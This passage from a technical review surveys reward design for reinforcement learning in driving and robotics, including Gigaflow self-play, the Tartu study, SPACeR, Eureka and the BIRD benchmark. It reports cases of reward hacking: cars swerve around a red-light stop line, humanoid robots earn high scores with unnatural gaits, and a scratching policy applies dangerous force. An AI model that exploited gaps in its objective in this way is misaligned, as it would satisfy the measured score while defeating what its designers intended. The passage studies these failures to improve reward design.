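Detailed rewards are also still used. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a reward that includes progress, lane position, heading and speed, with a penalty of 500 for a collision and a bonus of 200 for reaching the goal. In *PlanRL* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues kept Roach's reward terms but changed the policy's output. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position instead of setting the steering and throttle directly, and a planner works out a smooth path. They report beating earlier reinforcement learning drivers, including CaRL,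 on two older CARLA benchmarks. This shows that Roach's reward can still produce a competitive driver, but the planner may be the main reason for the result, and the experiment does not repeat the mini-batch comparison.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that nuPlan hardly tests how a car deals with other drivers, because a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can beat CaRL there. On their harder test, built from 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, PDM-Closed scored 24.0 against standard simulated traffic. A PPO agent with a reward that covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal scored 46.7. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, however, PDM-Closed led by 63.7 to 58.8. Distelzweig and colleagues say their simple reward needed almost no tuning but neglected comfort and lane keeping, which Jaeger and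 colleagues had covered with soft penalties.

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) dispute that CaRL's reward is simple, calling it "heavily engineered". Their own reward measures how close the car stays to the position and speed of a recorded human driver, much like the tracking rewards for humanoid kicks. It needs no terms for speed limits, lanes or comfort, but collisions, leaving the road and straying too far from the recording still end the episode with a penalty. Their method scored 90.4 in nuPlan's replayed traffic and 86.5 in reactive traffic, while CaRL had scored 91.3 and 90.6 on the same scenes. Canevaro and colleagues left CaRL out of their comparison, which they limited to methods that learn mainly from human driving.

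## Driving learned by self-play with randomised rewards

CaRL learned among cars that followed fixed rules or replayed recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy among copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map, from pedestrians and cyclists to trucks, and a single policy controls all of them. The policy learned with PPO, without any human driving data.

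### Waypoints and small rewards

Each driver starts at a random place and has to reach a destination by way of up to three waypoints. The first of these targets can be anywhere on the map, and each later one is 20 to 200 metres from the one before. The driver gets a reward of 1 once for each target it reaches. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly draws each driver's weights for most of the other reward terms.

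| Term | Reward or penalty | Random range |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached | 1 | Counts within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | −weight per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing against the lane | Up to −weight × (1 + k × speed) per second | 0.00025 to 0.025; k from 0 to 1 |
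| Position in the lane | Small reward near a preferred position, penalty further away | 0.00025 to 0.0075; position up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Reversing | −weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward | 0.0025 per second | Fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

The first target may be more than a kilometre away, so the reward can be sparse for an individual driver. But training ran up to 5.8 million drivers at once, and thousands of them probably started close to their first target by chance. The discounting is also mild. With γ = 0.999 and 0.3-second steps, a target 1 km ahead keeps 72% of its value for a car driving at 10 metres per second.

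A driver could collect the small rewards for moving forward and keeping to the lane by circling for ever, like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, but driving to a target is always worth more, leaving penalties aside. Reaching a single target gives a reward of 1, while endless driving has a discounted return of about 0.95 even with the most favourable weights.

### One policy for many kinds of driver

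Ordinary training fixes the reward weights, and a designer who wants a more cautious car has to change them and train again. Gigaflow gives each driver's weights w to the policy as an input, next to what the driver observes:

action = π(observations, w), with reward = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ

In reward conditioning, the same situation occurs in training under many different reward weights, and the policy learns which behaviour yields the most reward under each. The designer can then set the weights w to any values within the trained range and get the matching driving style without further training.

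The weights affect whether a driver stops at a red light. Suppose a driver expects rewards worth 4 beyond the light. Waiting ten seconds delays them by 33 steps and reduces their value by about 3%, or 0.13. If we ignore the risk of a crash, the driver does better by running the light only if its red-light weight is below 0.13.

If the light stayed red for a minute, waiting would reduce a driver's reward by 0.73, and most drivers would get more reward by running it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. They report that the trained policy also waits at the much longer red lights in other simulators, and attribute this to its purely reactive design.

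The random weights also make the traffic varied. A driver can't see the other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to be ready for cars that run red lights or, more rarely, drive against traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also varied the size and handling of the vehicles. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned from having to avoid these drivers, but not from their own experience.

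To find out which settings mattered most, the researchers ran the driver through the same nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of reward weights and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close the car had to get to its target. A driver with a low weight on facing the right way would make a U-turn to reach a target behind it.

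Reward conditioning still requires the designer to make choices. As Distelzweig and colleagues point out, the designer chooses the ranges from which the simulator draws the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

### 1.6 billion kilometres

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics cards. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, a run costs under $8,000.

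Most of this driving is uneventful and teaches the policy almost nothing, because the critic already predicts the return correctly. The training program therefore discards the roughly 80% of steps where the outcome was close to the prediction. Discarding them more than doubled the training speed and, in a shorter test, also produced a better driver. Some skills needed very long training. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, cars from the left lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km.

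Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on several benchmarks without retraining it. The table shows its scores alongside those of the best earlier system in their comparison.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
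| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

Waymax, a simulator built on recordings from Waymo's cars, has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one that multiplies progress by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. The policy had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps, so CARLA's roads were closer to its training data than those of nuPlan and Waymax. In all the tests, the policy received the positions of other road users instead of camera images.

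Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). They compare this with a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. But they measured the 3 million km in their own simulator, after removing the random disturbances in how the cars handled and setting every car's reward weights for safe driving. The policy also made decisions more than four times as often as in training, and saw other vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The result shows that 50 copies of one policy, all set to drive safely, rarely hit each other, but it does not give a crash rate among human drivers.

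The reward does not require this level of safety either. At the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second lowers a car's score by 4 points, as much as missing four targets that may be less than 200 metres apart. By Knox and colleagues' measure, this reward would allow very frequent crashes. The cars apparently crashed so rarely because, with enough practice, they could avoid nearly every collision without missing any targets.

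### An attempt to build on Gigaflow in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained similar policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and eventually want to use them on a real car in the city. They used the open simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Each scene had 32 drivers in an area 200 metres square, and each driver had up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart.

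| Term | Reward or penalty | Random range |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint reached | 0.25 | Counts within 1 to 3 m |
| Collision, or hitting the road edge | −weight × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 for each |
| Crossing a red stop line | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | −weight per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in the lane | Small reward near a preferred position | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Facing against the lane | Up to −weight per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
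| Moving forward | 0.00025 per step | Fixed |

In the Tartu version, the collision weight multiplies the whole collision penalty, so a driver with a weight of zero loses no points for crashing. In Gigaflow, that driver would still lose 1 point for a crash at 10 metres per second.

Sisask and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and a simpler network called Deep Sets. For testing, they set most reward weights to their maximum. The table gives the CARLA Driving Score, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

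| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The Transformer collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so these collisions explain little of the gap between the two. On the first set of routes, the Transformer would have scored 84 if it had committed no infractions. It ran red lights there at a rate of 2.20, against 0.01 for Gigaflow, and stop signs at a rate of 0.73, against zero.

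### Red lines and stop signs

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference between the training rules and CARLA's. In training, a car lost reward if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car crosses the line before the light turns red but is not fully inside the junction when it does.

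The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line on the map covers only the lane entering the junction, so the cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line.

This behaviour fits the reward. At the weights used for testing, the car loses 1 point for crossing the red line. It loses about 0.25 points per second for facing against the lane, if the program measures its direction against the oncoming lane. The car then loses fewer points by taking a detour of less than four seconds than by driving straight through the red light. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which would apply whichever lane the car used.

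They cannot explain why Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran red lights, although its designers seem to have defined the penalty in much the same way. The weights don't obviously explain it. At Gigaflow's highest settings, a car loses 0.275 points per second for driving against the lane at 10 metres per second and 1 point for running the light. A short detour would therefore have lost fewer points there too, but the cars seem to have rarely used this loophole.

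The stop sign violations have a simpler explanation, because the cars were not rewarded for stopping. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and Sisask and colleagues treated them all as yield signs, which are much more common in the city. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no one to yield to. In another 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous.

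The policy learned to avoid other cars without learning which car has priority, and it does not seem to use stop lines. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 scenes.

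Gigaflow may have had the same gap in its reward. The paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed reward in the appendix penalises only running red lights. The trained policy still had almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA.

### What the reward does not explain

Several of the failures had other causes. The cars sometimes stopped midway through tight turns even when they had room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar, because their policies had never been trained on CARLA's maps. Some cars hit light poles because they could not observe them.

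The Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. Larger networks made little difference in early tests, but the amount of experience may have mattered more. The Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57, while Gigaflow trained on 9,500. Because the systems differed in so many ways, the effect of a better reward alone cannot be determined from the CARLA scores.

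Reward conditioning worked in Tartu, within limits. Drivers kept close to their preferred position in the lane. Pairs in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but were involved in 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a weight that low, and the other driver's weight made little difference. The off-road weight had a clear effect only below about 0.25, and above that drivers stayed on the road equally well.

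### A simple and a complex reward in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested more directly whether self-play prepares a driving agent for drivers it did not train with. They trained two PPO agents with the same network for 100 billion steps each, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. Both agents had fixed reward weights, so neither used reward conditioning.

| Term | Simple reward | Complex reward |
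|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 1 | 1 |
| Collision | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Leaving the road | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 0.05 |
| Facing against the lane | 0 | 0.025 |
| Position in the lane | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Moving forward | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | 0 | 0.005 |
| Time spent moving | 0 | 0.000025 |

The agents then drove among copies of a self-play agent and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. The agent with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when driving among the copies. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. The agent with the complex reward showed the same pattern with a larger gap, despite its much heavier crash penalty.

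Distelzweig and colleagues also give collision rates for the simple reward in other kinds of traffic. The table shows the share of the 1,000 interactive scenes in which the tested driver caused a collision. PDM-Closed is the hand-written planner described earlier, and SMART is a model that imitates recorded human driving.

| Surrounding traffic | PPO, simple reward | PDM-Closed | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
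| Copies of the PPO agent | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 5.9% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| Recorded human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% | 8.7% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play agents overfit to their training partners and that more training does not fix this. The collision rate rises steeply among recorded drivers partly because recorded cars do not react when the agent does something the original driver did not. SMART had no self-play partners to overfit to, but its collision rate also rose fourfold between the PPO copies and the IDM cars, so some traffic is harder to drive in. The PPO agent's rate rose eightfold, however, so harder traffic probably does not explain the whole increase. PDM-Closed had few collisions anywhere, but it reached its goal in only 17% to 35% of these scenes, compared with 64%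 to 97% for the PPO agent.

The experiment shows that neither a longer list of reward terms nor more practice against the same kind of driver is enough, but it does not show that Gigaflow's method fails. Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning with making Gigaflow robust, and Gigaflow's low collision rates among the rule-driven cars of nuPlan and Waymax support this claim. But Gigaflow also varied the vehicles and included erratic drivers, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the random reward weights.

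Setting the reward weights for caution does not always make a reward-conditioned driving policy safer. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a separate reward-conditioned policy and gave it aggressive, normal and cautious settings. It collided most with the aggressive setting, but slightly more with the cautious setting than with the normal one. The cautious and normal settings had the same collision weight, but the cautious one had higher weights for comfort and lane position. They suggest that the cautious version's hesitation in dense traffic provoked collisions.

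### Adding a model of human driving

Some of the missing behaviour is hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general rule that a program could use to decide whether a car has yielded at a line. Recordings of human driving offer a way to teach such behaviour without defining it.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, first trained a reference model on recordings from Waymo's cars. At each moment, it gives a probability for each of 200 short movements that a human driver might make next. Self-play then uses this model in two ways. One adds a reward for every action, equal to the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

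r = task reward + α · log π_ref(a|s)

The other subtracts a penalty from the objective that PPO maximises. The penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), depends on how much the policy's probabilities differ from the model's.

These signals favour different behaviour. Suppose 60% of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. The added reward is log 0.6, or −0.51, for a policy that always goes left and averages −0.67 for one that copies the human mixture, so it favours always going left. The KL penalty is 0.51 for always going left and zero for the human mixture, so it favours keeping the mixture.

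The experiments fit this account. The realism score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the simulated traffic resembles the recordings. The path error is the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of 32 attempts.

| Training signal | Realism | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and log-probability reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
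| KL penalty, with penalties for crashes and leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The last version had no reward for reaching a goal. The model of how people usually drive was enough to keep the cars moving, so it replaced the sparse goal reward as well as the rules of conduct. Dropping the goal reward also removed an incentive for cars to accelerate unnaturally to arrive sooner.

In Chang and colleagues' main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It had fewer collisions than the imitation models and ran about ten times as fast.

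The gain in realism comes partly from the reference model having learned from the same collection of recordings that defines the score. The score measures how closely cars match the recorded drivers, rather than how well they drive. In one scene, a SPACeR car went safely straight on and lost points because the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot. Where faulty sensor data made a recorded car appear to crash, cars that also crash score higher. These results don't show whether SPACeR's cars would stop at a stop sign or give way to the car with right of way.

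SPACeR can tolerate a weak model of human driving. With a reference model that scored only 0.64, the policy still reached 0.73. But even the weak models had learned from Waymo's recordings, so this does not show that a little data would be enough. Those recordings come from American cities, and a team in Tartu might need local ones to teach the policy local driving habits. *TerraZero* (2026) also describes the separate reference model as an added burden, although a SPACeR car needs it only during training.

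Researchers disagree about how much human data to use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount to self-play, which Sisask and colleagues cite as a possible way to teach the behaviour they could not reward. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human recordings. It gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, goals and ways of moving, so the designers again have to specify the conduct they want from each kind of road user.

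## Tuning rewards by trial and error, by hand and with language models

Most of the rewards described so far were designed by trial and error, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and revises the reward. Sisask and colleagues, for example, proposed a new penalty after they saw cars driving around the stop line. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. All the driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it.

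### The reward and the score

The loop involves two measures that are easy to confuse. The agent learns from the reward R. The designer judges the finished policy by a score F, such as the share of test episodes that end in a goal. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction in 2009. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states it, the reward design problem is to find

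R\* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces when it trains with R in a given environment, and E averages over the random variation in training.

For Hausknecht and Stone's soccer player, R was the sum of four terms and F was the scoring rate. F can be sparse because it is only used to rank policies after training.

The formula also contains the algorithm. A perfect learner would need only the true reward, so anything a designer adds makes up for the weaknesses of a particular learner. The best R may therefore change with the algorithm, the discount factor or the length of training. Testing a single R takes at least one full training run, so the search is slow.

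### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards for a small simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It is hungry at every step except the one right after it eats, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps without hunger.

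The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the true reward and the one a participant submitted.

| State of the agent | True reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Thirty people took part, more than half of them doctoral students. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried four rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, but 97% of participants shaped it.

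Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who had tried only the easier, adjacent layout would not have noticed that a reward failed in the other.

The usual cause was ranking the states from worst to best and assigning rewards in that order. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, including the one whose reward appears in the table. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so how long it can stay in each state also matters. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

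Under the participant's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. The agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there, or 2.7 in total. It can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10, and it loses about 9 on the walk back. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns about 0.18 per step, including the occasional thirsty step. Most trips earn less than this estimate, because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. The 0.3 reward has the same effect as the nearness reward in the cycling example.

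### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a good reward for one learner is good for another. They trained agents with 5,196 different sets of the four numbers, using Q-learning, a simple form of value learning, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a pair of rewards came in the same order in both rankings 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

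One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. It led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training at γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. An endless run of −1 is worth −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so the learner may have needed longer to get its predictions right at the higher γ.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Their rankings of the rewards had little in common, except for a modest correlation of 0.25 between PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward.

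The most extreme case was a reward that scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated this test with 30 new runs per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference remained large, but part of the original gap was due to chance. Such chance variation also lowers the correlations, so the best reward probably depends less on the learner than the correlations suggest.

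The participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This count may be too high, because the test did not use the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, and each discarded reward had three chances to outperform the submitted one.

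Hungry Thirsty is a single toy task, but the success of Roach's driving reward also depended on a training setting, the mini-batch size. This sensitivity makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If researchers adjust a reward until their own method works, a rival method tested with it may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues therefore advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

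### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed most of the loop to GPT-4, then a leading language model:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the relevant source code of the simulator, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. The system trains a policy with each one and measures its score F.
3. It keeps the best reward and reports to GPT-4 how the score and each reward term changed during training.
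4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

Reporting each reward term separately helps because the score alone does not show which part of a reward is failing. When Ma and colleagues left out this breakdown, results on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. In 83% of cases, its rewards beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the average normalised improvement was 52%. This result inspired many later systems, including the one for Gran Turismo. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but most of the models that have replaced it in this role still work in the same loop.

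Eureka had more opportunity to search than the human designers did. It ran five searches per task, with up to 80 training runs in each, and selected rewards by the same score used to compare them with the human rewards. But Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that suited the human rewards.

In one printed example, a robot hand turns an object. GPT-4's first reward increased with the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. A revision corrected this and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost disappears at higher speeds. A faulty term like this can remain if the trained policy still scores well, because the system selects rewards by their results.

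When teaching a simulated humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues also let a person replace the automatic report with written comments. The resulting policy ran a little slower than the one Eureka had optimised for speed. Most of the 20 people who watched both still preferred it, so the score had left out something they cared about.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Later methods changed many parts of the loop at once, and each came with its own tests. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced the BIRD benchmark. BIRD implements 14 methods in one program, so methods that share a step also share its code.

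The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four. Some methods have access to the benchmark's score or its handwritten reward during the search. Others rely on a model that rates the trained robot's performance from images.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. A method called RDA did better on the fourth, although it relies on a model's ratings. No other method consistently beat the rest.

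The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | Judges each reward by the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most under that reward |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the language model a summary of the results |
| Task success as the score | Ranks rewards by whether the policy completes the task |
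| Four-turn history | Shows the language model its last four exchanges |

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look clearly helpful by chance, so one of the four that looked helpful may not be. Most of the more elaborate ideas made no clear difference, including several of the researchers' own.

Next, they developed a new method by starting from RDA and trying 24 variations on four robot-arm tasks. The last, ERA-U, raised the success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points. They then created ERA-S by changing one setting, so that the search ranked rewards by the benchmark's own measure instead of a model's rating.

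Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and this order held without the tasks the researchers had used for development. The paper also says that ERA-U ranks above every method that sees the benchmark's measure "except REvolve", so ERA-U's lead over REvolve is doubtful. A practical drawback of ERA-S is that, on most sets of tasks, it ranks new rewards by the return under an existing handwritten reward, which a designer with a new task would not have.

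More rounds of revision did not bring the generated rewards closer to the handwritten ones. The researchers compared rewards with a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means two rewards have the same best policies, and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance started at about 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the handwritten one did not score better. Different rewards can evidently train equally good policies, as the reward design problem allows.

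### High scores for strange walking

Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of the trained robots, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had moved naturally. The table shows how well their completion ratings matched the benchmark's score, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking.

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation with the score |
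|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 |

In the humanoid clips, nine policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these robots flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place. These policies earned about as much reward as the learned ones. The benchmark's reward combines posture, speed and low effort, and evidently none of these terms requires a normal gait.

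An odd gait may not matter to every designer, and the instructions did not ask for a natural one. Excessive force is a more serious problem. One policy that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the handwritten reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The ratings are limited evidence because only two people, both authors, gave them. The raters agreed well on completion (0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). They found 11 of the 75 clips they considered successful unnatural, so high scores did not usually go with strange movement. BIRD covers only robot control, not soccer or driving, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to either.

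### A cheaper search for the same score

Automation makes the search much less work, because no designer has to write 40 rewards and watch 40 robots. A search on the robot-arm tasks took about five hours on eight processors, and one on the humanoid tasks took about 24 hours of graphics-processor time.

The search still selects whatever scores highest on F, even when the score is misleading. Suppose all 40 policies in a search succeed half the time, and the system tests each in ten episodes. In about nine searches out of ten, the policy it selects will have succeeded at least eight times by chance. Further tests correct this error, and Eureka trained five new policies with each final reward for its published results. But further tests do not help when F leaves something out, because a policy that exploits the omission will keep scoring well.

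In soccer, a designer can compare rewards by counting goals, but choosing by goals alone would allow robots that roll to the ball or break their knee gears. Driving has no comparable count, so even if a language model proposes a hundred rewards, someone still has to decide how many kilometres per crash are acceptable.

Replacing the score with a model that rates video of the robot also has problems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the model's ratings were about as accurate as human ones for poor policies. For the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The search therefore has less reliable ratings to work from once the policies become good. In some clips, the camera angle hid important parts of the scene, but the model scored them anyway, and a person had to notice the fault. Human comments had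 likewise made the clearest difference to conduct in Gran Turismo.

### Driving rewards from models that see

In driving, some researchers have such a model supply part of the reward itself. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a car in CARLA with a model that compares images with text. The model measures how closely an overhead view of the road matches "the road is clear with no car accidents" and how closely it matches a description of a collision. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, a larger model also writes a description of the danger, and the system compares the camera image with it.

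These comparisons produce a safety rating between 0 and 1, which sets the desired speed:

desired speed = safety rating × maximum speed

The rest of the reward multiplies a score for keeping to the desired speed by scores for lane position, heading and stability, and gives a large penalty for collisions. The models replace only the handwritten obstacle rules that had caused trouble in Roach. They could bring back Roach's loophole, because a stationary car earns the full speed score whenever the rating is zero. But the trained car kept moving, at an average of 23 km/h.

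The table gives results from the end of training.

| Reward | Routes per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0.26 | 8% | 130.8 |
| LORD (similarity to descriptions of danger) | 0.72 | 6% | 60.9 |
| REvolve, with human feedback | 2.78 | 77% | 1.18 |
| REvolve, automatic | 3.65 | 93% | 0.81 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 3.97 | 19% | 1.61 |

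The first two rewards mostly taught the car to stay still, as Knox and colleagues' critics would have predicted. Huang and colleagues conclude that DriveVLM-RL is much safer than the rewards that REvolve's language model wrote. The share of episodes with a collision supports this, but the collisions per kilometre favour REvolve. The two measures are inconsistent, since a car that crashes in 19% of episodes and covers 1.35 km in each should have about 0.14 collisions per kilometre. Huang and colleagues also reused REvolve's published rewards rather than rerunning its search for their heavier traffic, so the rewards may have suited the original setting better.

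In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a planned path from one camera image. The model correctly judged whether a path would lead to a collision 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the best general-purpose model. Using it as the reward for further training raised three planners' driving scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100.

The specialised model can score paths without a map or the exact positions of other cars, which handwritten rules need. But Chen and colleagues took most of its training labels, including those for collisions and progress, from a scoring system based on such rules. A larger model supplied the labels for running red lights and crossing solid lines. The specialised model's 98% accuracy on legality therefore measures its agreement with the larger model, which may have misjudged the scene.
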